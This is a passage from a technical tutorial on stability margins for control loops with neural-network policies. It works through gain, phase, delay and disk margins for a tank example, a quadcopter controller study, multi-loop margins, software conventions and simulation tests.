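The phase first reaches −180° at ω = π/2 = 1.571 radians per minute, where the gain is 0.72/1.571 = 0.458. The upper limit of the gain margin is therefore 1/0.458 = 2.18, or 6.8 dB. The phase reaches the equivalent of −180° again at higher frequencies, but the gain is lower there, so the limits are larger. The gain is not above 1 at any of these crossings, so the lower limit is zero.

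The other two margins depend on the crossover frequency, ω = 0.72 radians per minute, where the gain is 1. The delay contributes 0.72 radians, or 41.3°, of lag there, bringing the total phase to −131.3°. The phase margin is therefore 48.7°, or 0.851 radians. Dividing the phase margin in radians by the crossover frequency gives a delay margin of 0.851/0.72 = 1.18 minutes.

The linear loop would therefore stay stable if the process gain rose from 2 to just under 4.36, or if the delay rose from 1 minute to just under 2.18 minutes. These margins narrowly meet the aerospace convention of 6 dB and 45°. They apply only at this operating point, since the same weights give an unstable loop at u = 0. They also assume that only one quantity changes at a time, so the loop's disk margin is needed to cover simultaneous gain and phase errors.

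For a larger system, a program evaluates L over a fine grid of frequencies, finds every point where the phase is −180° or differs from it by whole turns, and computes 1/|L| at each. If the unmodified closed loop is stable, the largest value below 1 is the lower gain limit and the smallest value above 1 is the upper one. Seiler and colleagues suggest bisection as an alternative, in which the program tries a gain factor, tests the closed loop for stability, and halves the interval until the limit is precise enough. The frequency-response method doesn't need to approximate the delay, because e^(−iωθ) is easy to calculate exactly.

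The lower limit matters most for plants that need feedback to stay upright or on course. For example, the plant 1/(s − 1) with a controller gain of 2 becomes unstable if the gain falls by half. For an aircraft model in MathWorks' *stability margin of a simulink model*, cutting the loop at the plant input gives a lower limit of 0.163 times the nominal gain and an upper limit of 17.66 times. Judging this controller by its large upper limit alone would understate the risk of failure from too little gain, for instance if a control surface loses most of its effect.

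An infinite gain margin often means that the model leaves something out. MathWorks' water-tank example (unrelated to the tank here) has an infinite gain margin and 90° of phase margin at a crossover of 0.4 radians per second, so its delay margin is about 3.9 seconds. In a real tank, a pure delay, or a valve lag combined with a slow sensor, would make the gain margin finite.

### What digital execution adds

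A policy in a control computer reads the measurements at fixed intervals, computes a command, and holds it until the next run. The held command is on average half an interval old, so a hold with interval T acts like a delay of T/2 for slow signals. Its exact response is (1 − e^(−sT))/(sT), whose gain also drops slightly as the frequency rises.

Computing each command also adds delay. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024) notes that model predictive control, which solves an optimization problem for every command, can be so slow that the delay destabilizes the plant. The paper proposes a neural-network policy, which is quick to evaluate, and tests it on a distillation process. Even a fast network can still add a full cycle of delay if the control software holds each command until the next cycle starts.

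To include these effects, the engineer converts the plant to its sampled form, multiplies it by the policy's K(z), and evaluates the product at z = e^(iωT) for frequencies up to π/T. Suppose that the tank policy runs every half minute and updates its integral by I(k+1) = I(k) + 0.5e(k). The one-minute process delay is then two samples, and

K(z) = 3.6(z − 0.95)/(z − 1)

P(z) = 0.0975/(z²(z − 0.951))

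Their product is very nearly 0.351/(z²(z − 1)). Waiting one cycle before sending the command adds another factor of 1/z. The margins become:

| How the policy runs | Gain margin | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 2.18 | 48.7° | 1.18 min |
| Every 0.5 min, command sent at once | 1.76 | 39.2° | 0.97 min |
| Every 0.5 min, command sent one cycle late | 1.27 | 19.0° | 0.47 min |

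With the same network and process, slow execution reduces the delay margin by more than half. The 0.97-minute margin in the second row is 1.94 samples. Delay inside the computer comes in whole samples, so the margin must be rounded down. The loop tolerates one extra cycle and becomes unstable with two.

Delay margins are also easy to misread because MathWorks reports them in seconds for continuous-time models but in multiples of the sample time for sampled ones. For the aircraft model above, the software lists a delay margin of 14.39 and a phase margin of 44.5° at 5.39 radians per second. Dividing that phase margin in radians by its frequency gives 0.144 seconds, so 14.39 must be a count of 0.01-second samples, and reading it as seconds would overstate the margin a hundredfold.

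The calculation can also be reversed to find the slowest safe sampling rate from a delay margin. In *Time-Delay Margin and Robustness of Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this for a flight-control method that computes each command as a correction to the previous one. The method uses the last sample's command and acceleration, so its sampling period is a feedback delay. They also found that, for a single control input, the controller's estimate of how strongly the input acts must be more than half the true value at any sampling rate. Faster sampling compensates only for other modelling errors.

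### Critical delay from the characteristic equation

The delay margin is also available without a frequency plot. Izzo and colleagues delay the whole state that enters the policy by τ and look for the smallest τ at which the linearized loop can sustain an oscillation. With Aₛ for the plant's matrix and A_N for the matrix of the policy's feedback, the condition for a solution of the form e^(λt) is

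det(Aₛ + A_N e^(−λτ) − λI) = 0

At τ = 0, the roots λ are the eigenvalues from the local stability test. The roots move as τ grows, and the critical delay τ* is the value at which the first one reaches the imaginary axis. The equation has infinitely many roots because of the exponential, so a numerical solver needs a good starting guess to find the right one.

The guess comes from a Padé approximation, which replaces the exponential with a ratio of two polynomials. To first order, e^(−sτ) ≈ (2 − sτ)/(2 + sτ). Both sides have a gain of 1 at every frequency, and their phases agree at low frequencies. Izzo and colleagues use order 5 and apply it to each state separately. This adds five internal variables per state, so a five-state vehicle becomes an ordinary 30-state linear system. A program computes the system's eigenvalues for increasing τ, finds the τ at which the first one crosses the imaginary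 axis, and passes that value to the solver for the exact equation.

The tank example shows why the last step is necessary. If an extra delay τ brings the total delay to θ = 1 + τ minutes, the exact characteristic equation is s + 0.72e^(−θs) = 0. At the stability boundary, s = iω, so ω = 0.72 and ωθ = π/2. The total delay is then 2.18 minutes and the delay margin is 1.18 minutes, as before.

The first-order Padé approximation turns the equation into a quadratic:

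θs² + (2 − 0.72θ)s + 1.44 = 0

With the first-order approximation, the loop is stable as long as 0.72θ is below 2, where θ is the total delay. This gives a critical total delay of 2.78 minutes and a delay margin of 1.78 minutes, and the margin is about 50% too high. The second-order approximation gives a margin of 1.20 minutes, and the third-order result is within a thousandth of a minute of the exact answer. Low-order approximations are accurate enough when the phase lag from the delay is small, but here the lag is 90° at the stability boundary.

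*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) notes that a stability test on a Padé model applies only to that model, whose stability boundary may differ from that of the system with the exact delay. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), a language model proposes PID controller settings. The paper sensibly uses a fast Padé test to screen candidates during training and the exact delay to calculate margins later. One starting controller had a phase margin of 32.9° at 0.00585 radians per second, which gives a delay margin of about 98 seconds, and it overshot its target by 45%.

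### Twenty-seven quadcopter networks

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou applied this method to a family of trained neural controllers for a quadcopter in 2018. In the early 1990s, Troudet's *Robustness Enhancement of Neurocontroller and State Estimator* had already compared two neural designs for an aircraft by their gain and phase margins. The quadcopter study is unusual because it varied the architecture systematically while keeping the task fixed.

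The researchers modelled a Parrot Bebop drone moving in a vertical plane, with five states: two positions, two velocities and the tilt angle. The policy commanded the thrust and the rate of tilt. They computed the power-optimal flight to a hover at the origin from 200,000 random starting states, up to 10 metres away along each axis, and took 59 points from each flight. They trained networks with one to nine hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons on the resulting 11.8 million state-action pairs.

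Each network hovered slightly away from the origin, by between 0.001 and 0.01 in the model's units. The researchers located each true equilibrium, shifted the coordinates to put it at the origin, and linearized there. All 27 loops were locally stable. The slowest disturbance in each shrank to a tenth of its size within 0.59 to 2.54 seconds. The critical delays varied much more. The table gives the range over the three widths, with the average imitation error on flights outside the training set:

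| Hidden layers | Imitation error (× 1000) | Critical delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 to 31.7 | 0.134 to 0.140 |
| 2 | 7.3 to 11.3 | 0.026 to 0.034 |
| 3 | 6.6 to 7.9 | 0.022 to 0.024 |
| 4 | 5.9 to 7.5 | 0.026 to 0.050 |
| 5 | 5.9 to 7.9 | 0.037 to 0.060 |
| 6 | 5.9 to 6.5 | 0.039 to 0.091 |
| 7 | 5.9 to 6.3 | 0.050 to 0.071 |
| 8 | 6.0 to 6.6 | 0.042 to 0.069 |
| 9 | 6.0 to 7.4 | 0.024 to 0.091 |

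Adding a second hidden layer cut both the imitation error and the critical delay by about two thirds or more. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between optimality and delay tolerance. They saw no clear relation between architecture and margin among the deeper networks. With nine layers, for example, the critical delay was 0.091 seconds at a width of 50 and 0.024 seconds at a width of 200.

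The gap between one layer and several is probably real, since the delay margins of all three one-layer networks are within 6 milliseconds of one another and far above the rest. One explanation is that the optimal controls change abruptly at the target, so a network that follows them closely needs steep slopes nearby, which produce high loop gain. This explanation is incomplete, because networks with six or seven layers imitated the optimal controls at least as well as those with three and tolerated about two to four times the delay. The table has only one network for each architecture, so differences among the deeper networks could partly reflect chance in training.

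The study delayed every measurement equally, which has the same effect as delaying both commands equally, so τ* is a margin for the vehicle's computing and actuation time. It doesn't measure how much delay the loop could tolerate in a single sensor. The study did not calculate gain margins.

### Later calculations for learned controllers

Li, Öztürk and colleagues (2019), in *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations*, used the same method before flying such a network on a real Bebop. Their network had three hidden layers of 100 neurons and imitated nearly time-optimal flights. Its critical delay at hover was 63.8 milliseconds. They then simulated complete manoeuvres with delays of 0, 18 and 36 milliseconds. At 36 milliseconds, little more than half the calculated margin, the vehicle could neither follow the optimal path nor hover at the end of it. They had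 expected the margin to be useful mostly for hovering, and a fast manoeuvre takes the network far from the point where they linearized it.

Other researchers have treated a network's transfer function as too hard to obtain. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) calls linear stability analysis hard for a learned autopilot and finds the margins by simulation instead. *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers* (2026), on power converters for electric trains, says the transfer function is not easy to find and tests stability with the Jacobian of the closed loop. But that Jacobian already contains the network's slopes, which can be combined with the plant's linear model to give L at the equilibrium with little extra work. The margins can then be computed from L, whereas the stability test alone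 only shows whether the loop is stable.

Several recent studies compute margins for linear controllers that use learning only to choose the gains. In *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), the controller retunes its PID gains as it runs. The researchers froze the gains at each step, formed L, and measured its distance from −1. In some phases the tuning had picked gains that could destabilize the loop, so they added a stability constraint. The constrained controller still tracked better than a fixed PID. They note that being stable with the gains frozen at each step does not guarantee that the loop is stable while the gains are changing.

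*Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines learned state feedback for a motor whose model omits a small electrical time constant. Such a lag acts much like an extra delay equal to the time constant at frequencies well below the lag's corner frequency. Even quite small time constants required a noticeably slower response to keep the loop stable, and larger ones required less aggressive tuning to preserve the margins, measured by the peaks of |S| and |T|.

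Wafi's paper is closest to the tank example. It trains policies on first-order processes without delay, then runs them with a Smith predictor, a process model that compensates for a known delay. The simulations also include valve stiction, friction that makes a valve stick and then jump, which adds another nonlinearity. For a linear controller, Wafi proves that the loop is stable if the error in the assumed delay times the peak of |sT| for the delay-free loop is below 1. The proof uses the fact that a delay τ changes a sine wave of frequency ω by at most a fraction ωτ of its amplitude.

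The same argument works for an ordinary loop. In the tank at u = 0.8, the peak of |sT| is 1.47 per minute, which guarantees stability for an extra delay of up to 0.68 minutes. The exact margin is 1.18 minutes, so the bound is safe but over 40% too low. Wafi stresses that for a neural policy such linear conditions apply only to a justified linearization around an equilibrium. The simulations measure how far apart the plant models are, but don't provide a margin for the trained network. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), most methods that train policies to cope with delay still rely on measured performance and offer no formal stability guarantee.

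## Disk margins for combined gain and phase errors, in one loop and in several

Gain and phase margins each allow for one kind of error, but the two often occur together. An oversized, slow valve, for example, changes both gain and phase. A disk margin measures how much combined gain and phase change a loop tolerates, and it extends to separate errors in several channels.

### A fragile loop with good margins

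Seiler and colleagues give an extreme example, a seventh-order loop that passes both classical tests but is still close to instability. Its phase margin of 45° and gain limits of 0.2 and 2.1 meet the aerospace convention. However, its Nyquist curve, calculated from their printed transfer function, comes within about 0.12 of −1 near 2.35 radians per second. A 10% rise in gain combined with 5° of extra lag at that frequency brings the loop to the edge of instability, although the gain alone could more than double before the loop became unstable.

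Engineers who designed controllers by hand from plots did not have to worry about loops like this, because their controllers had too few adjustable parameters to produce them. Seiler and colleagues warn that automated optimization over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop less robust to combined changes. If an optimizer scores a design by those margins alone, the Nyquist curve can bend towards −1 between its crossings of the real axis and the unit circle without lowering the design's score.

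A linearized policy can easily be this complicated. A recurrent network with 64 hidden states, for example, becomes a linear controller of up to 64th order. Good classical margins are weak evidence that such a policy is robust to combined gain and phase errors.

### The set of perturbations

Like the classical margins, a disk margin multiplies L by a factor f, but f can now change the gain and the phase together. Seiler and colleagues define the set of allowed factors as

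D(α, σ) = all f = [1 + ½(1 − σ)δ] / [1 − ½(1 + σ)δ] with |δ| < α

Here δ is a complex number, α determines the size of the set, and σ is the skew (unrelated to the activation functions σᵢ). When δ = 0, f = 1 and the loop is as modelled. For the values of α that matter most in practice, the set is a disk in the complex plane, centred on the real axis. Points in the disk on the positive real axis are pure gain changes, those on the unit circle are pure phase changes, and the rest combine the two.

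The skew σ sets the balance between gain increases and decreases. With σ = 0, the gain can rise and fall by the same factor, so α = 2/3 covers gains from 0.5 to 2. At α = 2, the balanced set fills the right half of the plane, so it includes any positive gain combined with any phase change below 90°. A positive skew allows more increase than decrease, and a negative skew does the opposite. With α = 0.5, MathWorks' *Stability Analysis Using Disk Margins* lists gain ranges of 0.33 to 1.4 for σ = −2, 0.6 to 1.67 for σ = 0, and 0.71 to 3 for σ = 2.

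### Deriving the disk margin

The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every f in the set. To find it, start from the condition for a self-sustaining oscillation, 1 + fL = 0. Dividing by 1 + L turns this into 1 + (f − 1)T = 0. The definition of the set gives f − 1 = δ/[1 − ½(1 + σ)δ]. Substituting this, and using T = 1 − S, leaves

δ · (S + (σ − 1)/2) = 1

At each frequency, then, the smallest δ that can sustain an oscillation has the size 1/|S + (σ − 1)/2|. The disk margin is the smallest of these values over all frequencies:

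α = 1 / ‖S + (σ − 1)/2‖

The double bars denote the peak magnitude over frequency. If the loop is initially stable, any perturbation δ smaller than α leaves it stable. The closed-loop roots move continuously as f moves away from 1, so the loop can become unstable only if a root crosses the imaginary axis, which requires a δ at least as large as α.

Three values of the skew give familiar quantities:

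- σ = 1: α = 1/‖S‖, the shortest distance from the curve to −1, also called the modulus margin
- σ = −1: α = 1/‖T‖
- σ = 0: α = 1/‖½(S − T)‖, the symmetric disk margin, which is also the smallest value of 2|1 + L|/|1 − L|

On a Nyquist plot, each disk margin corresponds to a region around −1 that the curve touches but doesn't enter. The region is the set of points −1/f for all f in the disk. For σ = 1 it is a circle centred on −1.

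### Guaranteed gain and phase ranges

A single number α is hard to judge on its own, so engineers convert it into ranges of gain and phase. The ends of the disk on the real axis are

- γmin = [2 − α(1 − σ)] / [2 + α(1 + σ)]
- γmax = [2 + α(1 − σ)] / [2 − α(1 + σ)]

The loop tolerates any gain factor between them if the phase doesn't change. The guaranteed phase change φ, with the gain unchanged, comes from the point where the disk's edge meets the unit circle:

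cos φ = (1 + γmin γmax) / (γmin + γmax)

For σ = 0 these shorten to γmax = (2 + α)/(2 − α), γmin = 1/γmax and φ = 2 arctan(α/2). For a gain factor γ other than 1, the phase change that the disk still allows is the solution of

γ² − γ(γmin + γmax) cos φ + γmin γmax = 0

The guaranteed ranges cannot exceed the classical margins, because each classical margin is the exact limit when only gain or only phase changes. For the loop above with a 3.6-fold gain margin and 29.1° of phase margin, Seiler and colleagues calculate α = 0.46. This guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.63 to 1.59 alone, or phase changes up to 25.8° alone. The upper gain limit is much lower than the classical 3.6, but the disk also covers every combination of gain and phase changes inside it.

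### The tank's disk margin

For the tank at u = 0.8, the loop is L = 0.72e^(−s)/s. The peak of ½|S − T| is 1.60, at 1.20 radians per minute, so α = 0.62. The disk guarantees gain factors from 0.52 to 1.91, or ±5.6 dB, and phase changes up to 34.7°. The classical margins are 6.8 dB and 48.7°. Passing separate tests of 6 dB and 45° therefore does not guarantee that a loop tolerates both changes together.

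This loop is simple enough to check exactly, and it stays stable as long as the gain factor times the total delay in minutes is below 2.18. If the gain doubles, the loop can tolerate only 0.09 minutes (about 5 seconds) of extra delay, which is equivalent to 7.5° of phase at the new crossover.

The disk is a good description of this loop for gain increases and a cautious one for decreases. With the gain 1.5 times its modelled value, the disk allows 27.0° of phase change and the true limit is 28.1°. With the gain at 0.7 times its modelled value, the disk allows 28.9° and the true limit is 61.1°. Other skews bring out this difference:

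| Skew σ | α | Guaranteed gain factors | Guaranteed phase change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (from T) | 0.77 | 0.23 to 1.77 | 45.2° |
| 0 (balanced) | 0.62 | 0.52 to 1.91 | 34.7° |
| 1 (from S) | 0.49 | 0.67 to 1.95 | 28.3° |

The values of α in different rows are not comparable because they measure disks of different shapes. Quoting the largest phase figure, 45.2°, as if the loop met the aerospace convention would also be misleading, because that figure comes from a disk that allows less gain increase than the others. MathWorks advises using σ = 0 unless gain errors in one direction are the main concern, and trying positive and negative skews together to see which direction is riskier.

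The last row also shows that the tank's curve comes within 0.49 of −1, so the peak of |S| is 2.05, slightly above the process-control limit of 2 from Skogestad and Grimholt. *Control Barrier Functions in Motion Control* (2026) sets the same limit for a motor-driven test rig by requiring a modulus margin (the smallest distance from −1) above −6.02 dB. It also requires a gain margin above 6.02 dB and a phase margin above 30°. The tank meets the gain and phase requirements but not the modulus margin requirement.

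### Margins as a function of frequency

The formula gives a separate margin at each frequency, α(ω) = 1/|S(iω) + (σ − 1)/2|, and the disk margin is the lowest point of that curve. For the tank with σ = 0:

| Frequency (rad/min) | α(ω) | Gain factor | Phase change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.62 | 9.4 | 77.9° |
| 0.72 (crossover) | 0.91 | 2.66 | 48.7° |
| 1.20 | 0.62 | 1.91 | 34.7° |
| 1.57 (phase of −180°) | 0.74 | 2.18 | 40.7° |
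| 3.00 | 1.88 | 31 | 86.3° |

The phase column equals the classical phase margin at crossover, and the gain column equals the classical gain margin at the frequency where the phase is −180°. The weakest point lies between these two frequencies, so neither classical margin measures it.

A plot of α(ω) can also reveal a weakness far from crossover. In another of Seiler and colleagues' examples, the plant has a lightly damped resonance near 10 radians per second, and the margins are weak both in a wide band around crossover and near the resonance. Since a model is usually less accurate at high frequencies, the weakness near the resonance could matter more than the one around crossover, even if its α is larger.

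The same curve gives a lower bound on the delay margin. As for the classical delay margin, the bound is the smallest value over all frequencies of the guaranteed phase change in radians divided by ω. With σ = 0, the guaranteed phase change approaches 90° at high frequencies, where L is close to zero, so dividing by ω drives the bound to zero. With σ = −1, the guaranteed phase change is 2 arcsin(1/(2|T|)), and it is unlimited where |T| is below ½. For the tank, σ = −1 gives a bound of 0.70 minutes, which is slightly better than the 0.68 minutes from the peak of |sT| but still about 40% below the true margin of 1.18 minutes.

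For one known loop, the exact delay margin is just as easy to calculate, so the bound is mainly useful when gain errors or other channels are also involved. Delay is also harder to design for than gain or phase because its effect depends on frequency. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2019), in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay*, described finding a plant's exact maximum delay margin as an open problem, unlike the corresponding problems for gain and phase. They used a frequency-dependent shift to improve the known lower bound on that margin.

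### The smallest destabilizing perturbation

The derivation also gives the perturbation that the loop can least tolerate. If |S + (σ − 1)/2| peaks at the frequency ω₀, substituting δ₀ = 1/(S(iω₀) + (σ − 1)/2) into the definition of f gives this perturbation, f₀. It lies on the edge of the disk and satisfies 1 + f₀L(iω₀) = 0.

For the tank, f₀ = 1.55 − 0.61i, which is a gain factor of 1.66 with 21.4° of lag at 1.20 radians per minute. The loop reaches the edge of instability if the process gain is 66% too high and the delay is 0.31 minutes too long. This matches the exact test, since 1.66 × 1.31 = 2.18. Either change alone would be well within its classical margin.

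A complex constant such as f₀ is not something that anyone can put into a simulation, so Seiler and colleagues turn it into a filter with real coefficients. The filter must equal f₀ at ω₀ and stay on the edge of the disk at every other frequency. They write δ₀ as ±c e^(iφ), with φ between 0 and 180°, and replace it by

δ(s) = ±c (s − β)/(s + β), with β = ω₀ tan(φ/2)

This expression has the gain c at all frequencies and the right phase at ω₀. For the tank, c = 0.624 and β = 3.86, with the minus sign, and the perturbation becomes

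F(s) = (0.524s + 3.86)/(s + 2.02)

The gain of F(s) is 1.91 for slow signals and falls to 0.52 for fast ones, much like that of an oversized, sluggish valve. Engineers can insert F(s) into a simulation of the nonlinear loop, which the next section discusses.

MathWorks' *Disk Margin and Smallest Destabilizing Perturbation* calculates the smallest destabilizing perturbation for the loop with α = 0.46. This perturbation raises the gain by 1.78 dB and shifts the phase by 23.2° at the critical frequency, giving the closed loop a pair of undamped poles at that frequency. The classical gain margin of about 11 dB does not indicate that such a small gain error matters.

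### Setting a required disk

To set a requirement, an engineer can start from the errors that the plant is likely to have. For σ = 0, solving the definition for δ shows that a perturbation f needs a disk of size

α = 2|f − 1| / |f + 1|

Suppose that the process gain might be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Putting f = 1.5 or f = 1/1.5 into the formula gives α = 0.4 both times. Other requirements convert in the same way:

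| Variation to cover | Required α |
|---|---|
| Gain up or down by a factor of 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Gain up by a factor of 1.5 together with 20° of lag | 0.53 |
| Gain factor of 1.7 and 30° of phase, one at a time | 0.54 |
| Gain factor of 2 | 0.67 |
| Gain factor of 2 and 45° of phase, one at a time | 0.83 |
| Gain factor of 2 together with 45° of lag | 1.05 |

The tank's α of 0.62 covers the first three rows. The "one at a time" rows use the formula in MathWorks' tuning software, which takes a target gain margin GM, as a factor, and a target phase margin PM, and chooses the smallest balanced disk that contains both:

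α = 2 max[(GM − 1)/(GM + 1), tan(PM/2)]

A disk of this size does not cover the target gain and phase errors when they occur together. At α = 0.83, a loop with its gain doubled is guaranteed to tolerate a phase error of 27.9°, not 45°.

Published values of α need checking against the definition used. A lecture in NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) recommends α of at least 1/3 and equates this with ±6 dB and ±37°. Under the lecture's own definition, in which α runs from 0 to 2, those ranges require α = 2/3, and α = 1/3 guarantees only ±2.9 dB and ±19°.

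If the real plant has been measured, the engineer can divide each measured frequency response by the model's response. The ratio at each frequency is f, which the formula converts to a required α for comparison with α(ω). Comparing at each frequency is better than applying one number at all of them, because the model's error usually varies with frequency.

Delay errors need the same frequency-by-frequency treatment. Suppose the tank's gain may be up to 1.5 times the modelled value and its delay up to 0.3 minutes longer. The balanced disk is again too strict at high frequencies, so σ = −1 is a better choice. With it, the loop is stable if |f − 1|·|T| stays below 1 at every frequency. The largest value of this product is 0.82, so the loop tolerates the error. The exact test confirms this, as 1.5 × 1.3 is 1.95, below the limit of 2.18. JuliaControl's Julia package *RobustAndOptimalControl.jl*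 has a function that builds a frequency-dependent bound on |f − 1| from a gain range and a maximum delay. The bound is slightly optimistic, according to the package's documentation.

A plant that changes with age gradually uses up this allowance. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) simulates a mass on a spring and damper and raises the feedback gain in steps from 0.5 to 3, which shrinks the disk margin to zero. The paper notes that the margin's dependence on a linear model limits its use on real systems. It suggests also monitoring the lag-1 autocorrelation of the measured signals, which is how closely each sample resembles the one before. A warning from that statistic would be a reason to refit the local model and recompute the disk margin.

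### Several loops at once

Policies with several measurements or actions can have independent errors in each channel. Two sensors may drift separately, or one valve may stick while another works normally. In a multi-loop margin, each channel i has its own factor fᵢ with its own δᵢ, and α is the largest size of the δᵢ for which the loop stays stable under every combination. Engineers compute this margin for the plant's inputs, its outputs, or both together.

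The calculation follows the single-loop one with matrices in place of numbers. The sensitivity becomes S = (I + L)⁻¹, and M = S + ½(σ − 1)I. With the δᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix Δ, the loop can sustain an oscillation at frequency ω when

det(I − M(iω)Δ) = 0

The structured singular value μ(M) is 1 divided by the size of the smallest diagonal Δ that satisfies this equation, where the size of Δ is its largest |δᵢ|. The multi-loop margin is 1 divided by the peak of μ over frequency. With one channel, μ(M) is |M| and the formula is the same as before. With more channels, μ is difficult to compute exactly, so programs compute upper and lower bounds, which are often close.

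The spinning satellite from the previous section, which tolerates any positive gain at one input but not 0.9 and 1.1 at its two inputs together, shows what the matrix adds. Its one-loop symmetric disk margin is 2, the largest value that this kind of loop can have. The reason is visible at zero frequency, where the sensitivity matrix is

S = [0, −10; 10, 0]

with the semicolon separating the rows. A one-loop test uses only the diagonal entries, which are zero and look ideal. The off-diagonal entries mean that a slow disturbance in one channel appears ten times larger in the other. With σ = 0, the condition for instability becomes

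1 + ½(δ₁ + δ₂) + 100.25 δ₁δ₂ = 0

The smallest solution is the pair ±0.0999, which corresponds to gains of 1.105 and 0.905. Seiler and colleagues report a multi-loop margin of 0.0997, and NASA gives a lower bound of 0.0997 and an upper bound of 0.0999. The gains of 0.9 and 1.1 in the example lie just beyond the limit.

If the errors can occur at both inputs and both outputs, the margin falls to 0.0498. Part of the drop occurs because an error at an input multiplies with an error at the corresponding output. MathWorks therefore recommends doubling an input/output margin before comparing it with a margin for the inputs or outputs alone. Doubling the satellite's margin gives 0.0996, so the satellite has no additional weakness.

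One-loop margins can also be the same for a better controller and a worse one. MathWorks' *diskmargin* uses the same satellite with a different controller, which feeds some of the second measurement into the first action. The one-loop margins are again unlimited in gain and 90° in phase, but the multi-loop margin is 0.375, nearly four times that of the earlier controller. It allows independent gain changes by a factor of up to 1.46 or phase changes of up to 21°.

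Cascades are a common source of such interaction in process plants. NASA's lecture includes an example with an inner loop that has a bandwidth of 30 radians per second and two alternative outer loops. The table lists the disk margins with the inner and outer loops closed.

| Outer bandwidth (rad/s) | Error in inner process only | Error in outer process only | Errors in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
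| 15 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The usual rule is to keep the inner loop much faster than the outer one. Breaking this rule reduced the margin for errors in both processes, cutting the phase change that the loops are guaranteed to tolerate from 46° to 21°. A trained policy that takes over the outer loop could break the rule unnoticed, because a reward for fast tracking favours a high bandwidth.

The extra channels can also be inside the plant. For the aircraft model discussed earlier, Seiler and colleagues find α = 0.774 at the plant input, which guarantees gain factors from 0.44 to 2.26. When they also allow independent errors in the vertical force and pitching moment inside the aerodynamic model, α drops to 0.428 and the guaranteed gain range narrows to between 0.65 and 1.54. The classical upper gain limit for this model was 17.66, but that limit applies only to a pure gain change at one cut.

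Input and output margins can also differ widely. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) analyses an aircraft controller built on a linear quadratic regulator, the optimal linear feedback for a quadratic cost. The Nyquist curve at each input stays at least a distance of 1 from the point −1, which guarantees stability for any gain factor above ½ and a phase margin of at least 60°. Adding a disturbance observer, which estimates unmeasured forces from the sensor signals, leaves these input margins unchanged. However, it introduces an upper gain limit of 32 dB at the yaw-rate sensor, which is still generous but would not show up in an analysis at the inputs alone.

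Margin requirements usually have to be lower for several loops than for one. According to JuliaControl's documentation, the margin for two simultaneous errors is often about half the single-loop value. NASA notes that large systems often cannot reach the margin it recommends, so engineers have to set the requirement for those systems from their knowledge of the plant. For a policy with many measurements, a sensible start is to list the sensors and actuators whose errors are independent, because including channels that cannot err separately makes the margin unnecessarily small.

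### Software and its conventions

The main programs use Seiler and colleagues' definition of α and a default skew of 0, but they differ in what they return.

MathWorks' diskmargin function, part of its Robust Control Toolbox for MATLAB, assumes negative feedback. Given L, it returns the one-loop margins and the multi-loop margin separately. Given the plant and the controller as two arguments, it returns the margin for simultaneous errors at the plant's inputs and outputs. It also returns the critical frequency and the smallest destabilizing perturbation, and it expresses gain margins as factors. If the unmodified loop is unstable, it returns a disk margin of 0. A companion function, wcdiskmargin, finds the smallest disk margin over a range of uncertain plant parameters.

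The free Python package python-control added a disk_margins function in *Version 0.10.2*. According to *control.disk_margins*, the user has to supply the frequencies at which the function evaluates the margins. If these are too far apart, the function can miss a narrow peak and report a margin that is too large. The resonance of Seiler and colleagues' plant is roughly 0.2 radians per second wide. Near it, 1,001 points spread logarithmically from 0.1 to 100 radians per second are about 0.07 apart, while 100 points are 0.7 apart and could miss it. *Disk margin example* gives the gain margins in decibels, so a result of 4.05 means a factor of 1.59.

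In JuliaControl's package, diskmargin returns the simultaneous margin when L has several channels, and loop_diskmargin returns the one-loop margins. The package can also plot the region of complex perturbations that leave the loop stable. The disk margin is the largest disk with the chosen skew that fits inside that region, so the plot shows how much of that region the disk leaves out.

Delays need some care in all of these programs. python-control's function accepts only transfer functions and state-space models, so a loop with a delay, like the tank's, needs a Padé approximation of adequate order. MATLAB's diskmargin also accepts frequency-response data, so the engineer can evaluate the delay exactly on a fine grid. Calculating 2|1 + L|/|1 − L| directly over the same frequencies takes a few lines of code and is a useful check on either result.

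## Testing margins by adding gain and delay to the nonlinear loop

The margins computed so far are for a linear model of the policy. Engineers check them by simulating the loop with the network itself and adding gain or delay until the loop no longer settles.

### Running the test

The test uses the full simulation, including the trained network, the valve's limits, the sampling and any filters. It has five steps:

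1. Run the loop until it rests at the operating point, and record the steady command.
2. Insert a gain factor or a delay at the place where the linear calculation cut the loop.
3. Disturb the loop slightly.
4. Watch whether the resulting oscillation grows or dies away.
5. Repeat with other values to narrow the gap between the largest value that gives decay and the smallest that gives growth.

Bisection is the quickest way to do the last step. If the tank, at its operating point of u = 0.8, is stable with no extra delay and unstable with 3 minutes, the next trial is 1.5 minutes. That gives growth, so the next two trials are 0.75 and 1.125 minutes, which both give decay. Nine halvings narrow the interval to less than 0.01 minutes, and the result should be close to the computed margin of 1.18 minutes.

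Bisection can miss a limit if the loop loses stability and then regains it as the gain changes. The loop L = 3(s+6)²/(s(s+1)²), the unusual case from the first section, becomes unstable when its gain falls below 0.22 times its original value but is stable again below 0.083 times. An engineer who tested a factor of 0.05 first would see the oscillation decay and conclude that there is no lower limit. It is safer to move away from a factor of 1 in small steps until the first unstable run, and only then bisect.

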